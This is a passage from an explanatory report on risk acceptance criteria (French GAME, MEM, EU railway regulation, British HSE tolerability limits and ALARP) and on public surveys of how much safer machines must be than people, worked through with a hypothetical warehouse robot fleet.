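GAME stands for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or globally at least equivalent. It is also called GAMAB, which replaces "equivalent" with "as good". The rule applies in France to guided transport, such as trains and metros. It requires a new system to offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system, as worded in *Risk acceptance criteria*, Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

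As a formula, GAME requires:

total risk of the new system ≤ total risk of the existing system

The totals cover all hazards, and the rule sets no limit on any single one. Haugen and Rausand explain that "globally" means the new system may distribute its risks differently. A driverless metro could have more accidents at its doors if a large enough drop in collisions offset them.

For the example fleet, the German breakdown of warehouse accidents gives a rough human column for the table below. The robot column is invented.

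| Injuries per year | Human pickers | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Strains | 17 | 2 |
| Falls | 18 | 8 |
| Falling objects and crushing | 25 | 60 |
| Everything else | 28 | 15 |
| Total | 88 | 85 |

The robots pass, although they more than double the number of injuries from falling objects and crushing. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how severe those injuries are.

GAME differs from a positive risk balance in small ways that can matter. A fleet with exactly 88 injuries would pass GAME but would not have a positive balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* describes GAMAB as requiring a new system to be safer than the old one, which is stricter than the French wording. GAME also tightens over time. Once a fleet with 40 injuries a year has run long enough to serve as the existing system, the next fleet can have no more than 40 injuries a year, rather than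 88.

### Finding an equivalent for a robot with many jobs

A robot that picks orders in the morning and mops floors at night has no obvious equivalent, unlike a metro line. The most detailed tests of equivalence are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which covers safety assessments of significant changes to railways. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must also be similar to those of the system being assessed.

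Fenced industrial robots would fail these tests as a reference for the example fleet because they don't share aisles with people. Human pickers work in the right conditions, but their injury rate is twice the private-sector average. A regulator could reasonably doubt that their work is "acceptably safe".

For a robot with several jobs, it is natural to weight each job's human rate by the hours the robot spends on it. If the fleet spent half its time in the warehouse, at 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers, and half carrying mail around offices, at the finance industry's rate of 0.3, the combined reference would be 2.35 and the fleet's yearly allowance would be 47 injuries. An operator who applied the warehouse rate to every hour would get an allowance of 88, so the robots need to log which job they are doing.

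Weighting still misses risks that come from combining jobs. A person who has just mopped a floor knows that it is wet when they return with a heavy box, but a robot might not carry that information from one task to the next. Human injury rates for the two jobs would not reflect how often the robot would have the resulting accident. Where a new system differs from its reference, the EU regulation sensibly requires the company to show that the system is still at least as safe, or to add safety measures for the differences.

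### MEM and the death rate of children

MEM, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the people with the lowest risk of accidental death. In Haugen and Rausand's derivation, "endogenous mortality" covers deaths from technology and activities, including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. In developed countries this death rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and the rule sets it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or one death a year per 5,000 children. A new transport system must not raise this rate significantly, and the rule limits the increase to 10⁻⁵ per person per year, a twentieth of the reference rate.

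Turning this allowance into an hourly rate requires the number of hours a person is exposed:

allowance per hour = 10⁻⁵ / hours of exposure per year

| Person exposed | Hours near the robots per year | Allowed deaths per person-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting truck driver | 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Full-time warehouse worker | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Resident at home 16 hours a day | 5,840 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Under the same yearly cap, an hour near the robots could thus be 20 times as dangerous for the truck driver as for the worker. But a robot can't easily be 20 times safer around one of them, so in practice it has to meet the hourly limit for the most exposed person.

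If 500 people work full-time beside the example fleet, MEM allows 500 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.005 deaths a year, or one every 200 years. American workers would have about 0.066 deaths over the fleet's 4 million hours, so MEM is roughly 13 times stricter. MEM limits the risk to each person, not the total, so with 2,000 people in the building it would allow one death every 50 years. It places no limit on nonfatal injuries.

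The reference rate now looks too high. In recent US statistics, about 15 of every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 die each year from all causes, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and accidents cause less than a third of those deaths. The rate MEM is supposed to describe is therefore below 5 × 10⁻⁵, under a quarter of the official figure, even in a country with a poor record on child safety. If the allowance stayed at a twentieth of the reference rate, it would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the fleet with 500 people around it would be allowed one death in 800 years.

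Another weakness is that every new system gets its own allowance. Twenty systems that each add 10⁻⁵ would double the reference rate, although each would comply. A warehouse might accumulate several allowances by installing picking robots, automated forklifts and inventory drones from different suppliers. A supplier could also register its picking and packing robots as separate systems and claim the allowance twice.

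New machines often replace dangerous old ones, so risks don't simply add up, but MEM gives no credit for the danger removed. A robot that eliminated ten forklift deaths and caused one would face the same cap as a robot that eliminated none. The simplest fix is to share one allowance among all the robots in a building, which requires someone, probably the operator, to track their combined risk.

### Three ways to accept a risk on European railways

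Neither GAME nor MEM is compulsory across Europe. Both are in an annex to the railway standard EN 50126-2 (iTeh Standards, 2017) that offers guidance, and the standard sets no numerical targets of its own. The EU regulation, which is binding, lets a company justify each risk in one of three ways:

- It can follow a recognised code of practice. If the code covers a hazard, the company needn't analyse that hazard further.
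- It can compare the new system with a similar one already in use, much as GAME does.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with legal criteria.

The company chooses the method, and its independent assessor may not impose a different one. *Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2014), a railway consultant's account of the process, gives braking as an example of following a code. The rules prescribe how quickly a train must slow down, so a train that does so is acceptable. Learned robots have few codes this specific, so their makers would often have to rely on comparison or estimation.

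Amendments from 2015 set two design targets for explicit risk estimates. When a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the company need not reduce the risk further if the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ when the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. Berg (2008), in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, reports that large aircraft fleets have met a level similar to the stricter target in service.

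A warehouse robot is more likely to kill one person than many, so the second target fits it better. For a fleet that works 4 million robot-hours a year, this target would permit 0.4 failures a year. The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles gives the same number, but it applies to deaths, whereas the railway target applies to failures that could cause a death. The railway target also applies to each function separately, so if each robot had ten functions whose failure could kill someone, the fleet would be allowed four such failures a year.

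The regulation restricts these figures to electrical and electronic systems and forbids their use as overall targets for a country's railways. It also requires companies to use their design and quality processes to control systematic failures, which recur under a particular combination of inputs. A robot running a learned policy that reaches for a worker's yellow sleeve whenever it sees one on a shelf has a systematic failure. The hourly failure rate depends on how often people wear yellow, so meeting 10⁻⁷ in one warehouse would prove little about another.

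### When a better average is not enough

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, think that a good average can hide unacceptable harm. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 deaths were originally pedestrians, there would now be 40 pedestrians among 50 deaths, and the overall risk balance would still be strongly positive.

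Koopman and Widen raise negligence as a separate concern. In one case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A driver who did this could hardly defend it by pointing to a low crash rate. Koopman and Widen also cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Few such incidents would show up in crash statistics.

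They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy. A positive risk balance could be one of these, alongside limits on the risk to particular groups and a requirement to obey the law. The German commission had a similar view, since it also proposed rules such as not choosing victims by their personal characteristics. The focus on the balance alone came mainly from the car industry. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, apply the idea of constraints beyond automated vehicles. They would require a robotaxi to guarantee that the people around it are safe and that it stays out of emergency lanes.

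The objection also applies to the example fleet. Suppose the fleet causes 40 injuries a year, ten of them to a crew of 20 night cleaners because the robots reverse without checking behind them. The fleet's total is less than half the human total, but each cleaner is injured once every two years on average, about 11 times the rate for warehouse workers.

One reply is that constraints can cause more injuries than they prevent, and Koopman and Widen accept that some might reduce net safety. If a regulator stopped the fleet until the builder fixed the fault, people would return to the work and have 48 more injuries a year than the robots caused. A one-month stoppage would lead to about four more injuries, which the repair would offset within five months by preventing later ones. A two-year stoppage would lead to 96 more, which would take nearly ten years to offset. It would probably be better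 to keep the robots away from the cleaners while the builder works on the fault.

Nolte and colleagues object instead that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough to include unfair or unlawful harm, and that Koopman and Widen's new vocabulary mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. This dispute is more about terms than about what a robot should be allowed to do, since an operator could reject the new definitions and still set a separate limit for cleaners.

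Waymo's figures weaken the worry about pedestrians, since injury crashes involving them fell even more than injury crashes overall. Crash figures don't cover the worry about fire engines, because a car can block one without crashing.

It is hard in practice to decide how many groups should get their own limit. If the fleet's 40 injuries fell at random on 20 equally exposed groups, each would average two a year, but there would be a 66% chance that at least one group had five or more. An operator who searched the log afterwards would usually find a group that looked badly treated. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, starting with those who have little say over the robots, such as night cleaners and visiting drivers.

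## Limits of tolerable risk and the duty to reduce risk further

To set separate limits for night cleaners and visiting drivers, someone must decide how much risk any one of them may face. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, has set limits on a person's yearly chance of dying. Even below those limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until doing so would cost grossly more than it is worth. Neither rule depends on how often human workers were hurt doing the same job.

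### Three regions of risk

The approach comes from nuclear power. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating one. People who accept a risk are content to leave it alone, while people who tolerate it put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the idea to work hazards in general and set out three regions.

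| Region | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the operator can reduce the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it |
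| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for more only if reasonably practicable measures exist |

HSE describes the figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. They cover only deaths, with a separate limit for single accidents that kill 50 or more people. Ten injuries a year among the crew of 20 night cleaners would therefore not breach any of these limits if nobody was at risk of dying, and only the duty to keep reducing risk would help the cleaners.

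The framework combines three criteria that regulators also use separately. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to some level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk for any individual. A utility criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure with its cost. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. Each has problems when used alone. An equity criterion can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and a utility criterion does not limit the risk to any individual. A technology criterion would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

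In the British framework, equity sets the upper limits, utility dominates below them, and technology plays a supporting role throughout.

### Upper limits that "rarely bite"

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". They were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Current death rates are far below the limits.

| Group or limit | Yearly risk of death | Deaths per million people |
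|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| British farming, forestry and related workers, 1999/00 | 1 in 13,000 | 77 |
| All US workers, 2024 | 1 in 30,000 | 33 |
| All British workers, 2025/26 | About 1 in 270,000 | 3.7 |
| US workers killed by running powered equipment, 2024 | About 1 in 720,000 | 1.4 |
| Broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 1 |

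The two national rates aren't directly comparable, because the American one includes road crashes and homicides. Even so, both are in the tolerable region, and the rate for powered equipment is almost low enough to be broadly acceptable.

The upper limit would be a very weak target for the example fleet. If 500 people work full-time beside the robots, an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 for each person means one death every two years. American workers would have about one death every 15 years if they worked the same number of hours as the fleet, so the robots could be more than seven times as deadly and still stay within the limit. At the broadly acceptable level, there would be one death among the 500 people every 2,000 years.

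A useful intermediate figure is a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants if a resident's risk would exceed that level. It can be strict because refusing permission for new homes costs much less than protecting existing ones. The same reasoning applies to robots that a company hasn't bought yet. The yearly limit under MEM, the German railway rule, is also 10 in a million.

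Public concern can lead to stricter rules than any of these numbers would require. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. A robot that killed a child could well provoke a similar response, even if the average risk was below one in a million.

### From a person's year to a robot's hour

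As with MEM, dividing a yearly limit by a person's hours of exposure gives an hourly limit. To get a limit for each robot, the maker also has to divide by the number of robots nearby:

allowed deaths per robot-hour near a person = yearly limit / (hours of exposure × robots nearby)

For someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside one robot, an annual limit of 1 in 1,000 is equivalent to 0.001 / 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A limit of one in a million is equivalent to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If four robots are always nearby, the limit for each is a quarter of the total.

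| Person and limit | Hours a year | One robot nearby | Four robots nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Worker, 1 in a million | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Visiting driver, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Visiting driver, 1 in a million | 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

These rates cover time when a person is near the robot. In the example warehouse, 500 workers each spend 2,000 hours a year with four robots nearby. That gives 4 million such hours, the same as the fleet's total operating hours. Each robot therefore has one worker nearby on average, and the worker rates in the last column apply to every robot-hour. If fewer workers were near each robot on average, the permitted rate per robot-hour would be higher.

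The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles looks much less cautious after this conversion. It would allow the fleet 0.4 deaths a year. If all of those deaths were among the 500 workers, each worker's yearly risk of death would be 1 in 1,250, just inside the region that British regulators call tolerable.

The calculation allots a worker's entire risk allowance to the robots, although the same worker also faces risk from forklifts and falling pallets. It also assumes that all workers are equally exposed to the robots. For a technician who spends every shift among twelve running robots, each robot must be three times safer than the table shows for four robots. HSE usually assesses a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, and for this fleet that person should probably be the technician.

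The hourly risk limit is more lenient for drivers because their visits are short, but this doesn't justify weaker precautions. HSE expects a machine that needs a guard to have one, even if it runs only briefly.

### The duty to reduce risk further

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") has its legal origins in coal mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the failure was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the leading case.

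In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner has done enough only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that employers must adopt a safety measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, rejects a measure as soon as it costs more than it is worth. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

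Most decisions are less obvious, and there is no official formula. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion is gross. Its nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predated the 1974 act that now governs British workplace safety.

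To compare a risk with the cost of reducing it, officials give the reduction a monetary value. The value of preventing a fatality was about £1 million in 2001 prices. This figure represents what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a life. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its spending, still uses this concept and refers readers to the transport department for the latest figure.

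### Whether the fleet needs another sensor

Suppose a rear-facing sensor would stop the example robots from reversing into people. It would cost £200 per robot per year, including maintenance and time lost to false alarms, or £200,000 for the fleet. It would prevent eight recordable injuries a year and one death every 100 years. These figures are invented, as are the values of £10,000 per injury and £2 million per death.

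Preventing the deaths is worth £20,000 a year and preventing the injuries £80,000. The sensor costs twice the combined benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. ALARP requires it if the factor for workers is three, because the cost is less than three times the benefit.

| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count deaths only | £20,000 | 10 | No |
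| Count deaths and injuries | £100,000 | 2 | Yes |
| Reversing robots do half as much harm | £50,000 | 4 | No |
| The sensor also saves £60,000 in damaged goods | £100,000 | 1.4 | Yes |

An operator that counted only deaths would leave the sensor out. The last row subtracts the savings from the cost, as HSE recommends. The operator can't argue that it is too poor to buy the sensor, since a company's ability to pay doesn't count.

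In many cases, the operator would not reach this calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats relevant good practice, such as official guidance and recognised standards, as the minimum. If good practice called for rear sensors, the operator would have to fit them or show that something else worked at least as well. For a new installation, the operator has to meet current good practice and then look for further improvements. An older installation may not need every upgrade, so it matters whether the operator considers the sensor before or after buying the fleet.

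Railways show how this works in practice. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that the infrastructure company Network Rail has used a new cost-benefit tool on three recommendations from accident investigators. The company agreed to improve its management of trackside vegetation after a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree. It decided against changing existing train-protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, partly because the change wouldn't have dealt with the slippery rails that investigators identified.

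Even an industry with plenty of accident data can apply the test unevenly. A 2025 review for the rail regulator, ORR, found a mature, numerical method for assessing level crossings. In a programme to protect track workers, it found no clear comparison of costs and benefits, and the people involved disagreed about the main reasons for the decisions.

### Learned robots and unknown failure rates

ALARP is harder to apply to robots with learned behaviour because there is little established good practice for them, and the new standards for service robots and balancing robots were unfinished in mid-2026. For new technology, HSE expects employers to follow existing good practice where it applies, then consider what more they could do to reduce risk.

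*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which Holmes, an HSE official, wrote in a personal capacity, describes a more cautious approach to new hazards. When nobody knows how likely a harm is, regulators give more weight to how bad it could be. For a robot with learned behaviour, this favours measures such as lower speeds and lighter arms, which limit the damage from a wrong movement even if nobody can predict it.

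Retraining can improve safety across a whole fleet because one new model can go to every robot, but it can also change movements that used to be safe. Suppose it costs £30,000 and prevents five injuries a year, worth £50,000. If it added no new risks, the operator would clearly have to do it. But if there were a one in four chance that the new model had a fault causing 20 injuries a year, the expected benefit would be zero. Tests before release could reduce that chance, so their cost belongs in the calculation.

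It is also unclear when the operator could stop retraining, since it can always collect more data. HSE says ALARP does not mean raising standards continually or adopting every possible control. An operator could reasonably retrain after a serious incident or at scheduled reviews rather than every week.

The biggest difficulty is that the benefit of a measure depends on a failure rate that the operator may not know. In the sensor example, halving the number of reversing accidents changes the answer from yes to no. A one-year trial of 50 robots would be unlikely to show which number is right. The trial would have a 67% chance of recording no reversing injuries if the full fleet would have eight a year, and an 82% chance if it would have four.

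HSE recommends varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes, especially when a company wants to show that a measure isn't reasonably practicable. Here the conclusion changes, and the burden of proof is on the employer, so the operator should probably fit the sensor until it has better data. This rule is sensible for a £200 sensor, but applying it to every conceivable device would make robots very expensive.

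van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, take up a harder case, robots that keep learning new skills after they are deployed. They argue that designers can't assign reliable probabilities to situations that they can't foresee, and that no method will make such a robot always act in line with human values. They would accept the remaining risk only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it later. This is close to the British combination of an upper limit, a duty to justify what remains, and periodic review. But it doesn't remove the need for a failure rate when someone has to decide whether a particular sensor is worth its cost.

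### Why matching human workers is not enough

Suppose a robot fleet causes 40 injuries a year where human pickers would have 88. If a cheap bumper would prevent ten of the 40, the operator still has to fit it. Under ALARP, the fleet is compared with the same fleet after an improvement, so beating the human rate is no defence. The duty applies even in the broadly acceptable region, although HSE may decide not to press a company there for a small reduction in risk.

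The human rate can still matter in an ALARP decision. If the robots caused 100 injuries a year, keeping the human pickers would be one way to reduce the risk, and the operator would have to explain why keeping them was grossly disproportionate.

The duty to reduce risk further could backfire by making robots so expensive that a warehouse keeps its human pickers. HSE considers a similar problem on the railways, where higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It doesn't expect train companies to take this into account, because they can't control how people choose to travel. A robot maker is in much the same position, but a warehouse company controls both the robots and the pickers' working conditions, so it has a better case for counting the injuries that robots would prevent. But a sensor that costs £200 a year is unlikely to stop the company from buying robots,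 so preventing those injuries would be a poor reason to leave it out.

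## How much safer than people the public wants machines to be

Under British law, a robot with a lower injury rate than human workers may still have to be made safer. Many people go further and want machines to be several times as safe as humans before accepting them at all. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys about cars and medical software, so it applies only loosely to warehouse robots.

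### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what people already put up with. He compared death rates with estimated benefits, separating activities people choose from risks they can hardly avoid, such as those of electric power. The public seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when it was voluntary.

Starr's estimate of the gap between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks rests on little evidence. Otway and Cohen (1975) found in *Revealed Preferences* that the curve for involuntary risks had only four data points. One of them, natural hazards, had no estimated benefit, so its position was arbitrary. When they left it out and fitted new curves to Starr's own data, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the gap depends on the size of the benefit and can vanish. People probably do mind imposed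 risks more, but how much more is unknown. British guidance sets its upper limit on risk ten times lower for the public than for workers.

In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 75 Americans online to repeat a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies. If one seemed too risky, they wrote down how many times safer it would have to be.

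On average, people who had just rated the risks of all 30 items wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while those who had rated the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. These cars had human drivers, so the answers do not necessarily show that people hold machines to a stricter standard. The factor was about 1, meaning safe enough already, for both home appliances and handguns. Participants nevertheless rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, so the factor people ask for is a poor guide to how dangerous they think something is.

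### Surveys on self-driving cars

The usual figure is that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. It comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated how acceptable traffic risks from human drivers were at a series of frequencies, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. Another group rated the same risks from self-driving cars. The researchers calculated the figure from these ratings by comparing the frequencies that equal shares of the two groups would accept.

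Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 South Koreans and looked at lesser harms as well:

| Harm | Times as safe, South Korea | Times as safe, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The figure of four to five applies to deaths, so a target for warehouse injuries should start from the middle row, where the Chinese respondents asked for about half as much.

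The same answers show that the limits people state can be far below the death rates they already live with. Half of the Korean respondents would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 out of 10, the same rating another group gave an ordinary taxi. This fits the earlier result but doesn't confirm the number, because the researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe.

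In surveys, Americans also hold self-driving cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 people how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it (*How safe is safe enough?*). Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, the average respondent wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%.

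A percentile like this can be less demanding than it sounds. In the earlier example of 100 pickers, 80 careful ones had a 2% yearly chance of injury and the other 20 had 14%. A robot safer than 79% of them would need a rate just under 2 per 100 full-time workers, making it a little over twice as safe as the average. At that rate, the fleet could cause about 40 injuries a year.

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most US drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be. They set this condition for feeling reasonably safe in one, buying one, and allowing such cars on public roads.

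### Medical errors and fears about robots

Hospital staff also tolerate fewer errors from software than from colleagues. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled 44 people in a Danish radiology department about diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from colleagues and 6.8% from AI. Human readers disagreed with experts in 10–14% of cases and the department's AI was wrong in 13%, so the AI would have missed the staff's limit despite performing about as well as the human readers.

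In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), 64% of about 630 specialists wanted screening software to perform better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of software that helps with a diagnosis.

Patients seem less concerned about the use of AI when they have to make trade-offs. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked 181 people to rank 13 ways of reading eye scans for retreatment decisions in macular disease. The options differed in error rate, speed, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked that reading. Error rate and checking mattered most. To the average participant, having a human read the scan first was worth about 3% as much as cutting errors from 10% to 5%. That average could hide strong preferences in both directions, and more than half of those who began the survey didn't finish it.

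Comparable figures for robots at work or at home are hard to find. Recent studies mostly record people's worries. *Robots in the City* (2026) surveyed 25 South Koreans about robots on streets. Several said they feared a malfunction or couldn't predict where a robot would go, and one had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing "like a seizure" as it fell. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes community sessions on wellbeing robots, where people worried that children might break a robot and get hurt, and discussed what tests could show that a robot was safe.

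Meeting a robot may reassure people. In *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025), 80% of participants rated a social robot's physical safety positively after using it in a public space. But a social robot that mostly talks gives people less reason to worry than a robot that carries boxes.

### Why people ask more of machines

People tend to trust an automated system less when they have less control over it. This helps explain why drivers hesitate to let a car drive itself, but not why people expect a self-driving taxi to be safer than one with a human driver, since the passenger controls neither.

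Harm seems worse to people when it comes from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, participants chose a vaccine that failed 2% of the time over one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A company that advertises its robots as a safety measure may therefore face more anger when one hurts someone.

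People also forgive human error more easily than machine error. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* found a radiologist's missed cancer understandable, but most expected technology not to make mistakes. Two explained that a software fault could repeat itself across many patients.

**Believing oneself better than average.** The median American in one of Shariff and colleagues' surveys claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Some of these people must be wrong, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. But most people can be safer than the mean, as in the picker example, so a careful worker has good reason to be unimpressed by a robot that only beats the mean.

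However, this belief may not cause the demand. After Shariff and colleagues told people about the bias, those people rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread, a gut-level fear linked to fatal and uncontrollable events, affected perceived risk more than it had in 1978. Among the students Liu and colleagues studied, lower trust explained why they found the risk of a self-driving taxi less acceptable than that of an equally safe human-driven one. Dread mattered more for whether they would ride in one. A self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as a human-driven one still frightened people more.

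A regulator could get quite different safety margins from the same public by changing the form of the question. The Danish staff answered a question about humans and then the same question about AI, which may have encouraged them to give different numbers. The eye patients ranked whole packages and showed almost no preference between humans and AI, yet many wrote in their comments that they wanted a human to make the final decision.

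### What people do when the machines arrive

Robotaxis are only a weak test of these answers. In an April 2018 American Automobile Association poll, 73% of Americans said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several cities, but that doesn't contradict the poll, because the other 27% could easily fill a few thousand taxis.

Waymo may also be meeting the stated demand. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that an insurance industry institute found its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which makes them about five times as safe. Waymo's claim of "more than 10 times safer" fits its record on serious crashes, but not the figure for all injuries. Since the cars are this safe, their popularity can't show whether people would have refused ones that were only twice as safe as human drivers.

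Single accidents clearly affect opinion. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car had been 63% in late 2017, before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, and none of the other deaths received nearly as much attention. But the poll measured fear rather than behaviour, and the pedestrian's death didn't stop another company from building a large self-driving service.

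### Whether to honour the demand

The argument against requiring a large safety margin is that more people could die while the machines are being improved to meet it. Kalra and Groves, in a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their model, allowing the cars early saved hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, because they began preventing deaths sooner and improved faster with experience.

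The same argument applies to the example fleet. A tenfold margin would cut its allowance from 88 injuries a year to about 9, and showing that the robots met it would take longer trials. Suppose the robots would cause 40 injuries in their first year and a third fewer each year after that. They would meet the lower limit after four years. Over those four years, human pickers would have 352 injuries and the robots would cause 96, so waiting to use the robots would result in 256 more injuries. The difference would be larger if the robots could improve only by working.

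The best argument against starting early is that accidents could set the technology back. Shariff and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both warn that people might reject cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, and the cars would then not save the lives they were predicted to save. In the warehouse, a backlash that removed the robots for about three years after the fourth year would cancel the whole gain from starting early, though nobody knows how likely such a backlash is.

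Another argument rests on fairness and doesn't depend on predicting a backlash. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish risks that society accepts from risks that are ethically acceptable. Ethical acceptability depends partly on who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it. By that standard, a visiting truck driver's objection should count for more than the warehouse company's approval. But a majority in a survey isn't enough to decide whether a risk is ethically acceptable either.

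In *Risk within reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue that society overreacts to risks from frontier technologies and does too little about familiar ones such as driving. They also warn that spending on safety can become extravagant when the people who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it. A truck driver, for example, can ask for a tenfold safety margin without paying for it.

If they cause a tenth of warehouse injuries, as assumed earlier, the benchmark is 8.8 injuries to other people by pickers in 4 million hours.

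| Required margin | Yearly limit from injuries workers suffer | Yearly limit from harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as people | 88 | 8.8 |
| 2.4 times as safe (China, injuries) | 37 | 3.7 |
| 4 times as safe (South Korea, injuries) | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10 times as safe | 8.8 | 0.9 |

On this assumption, a robot that is "ten times safer" by the usual benchmark is only as safe as a picker to the people around it. A regulator could reasonably require that level of safety for outsiders without relying on any survey. Making the requirement another ten times stricter would allow the fleet less than one injury a year, and no survey finding is solid enough to justify that.

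### Humanoids and a lower standard

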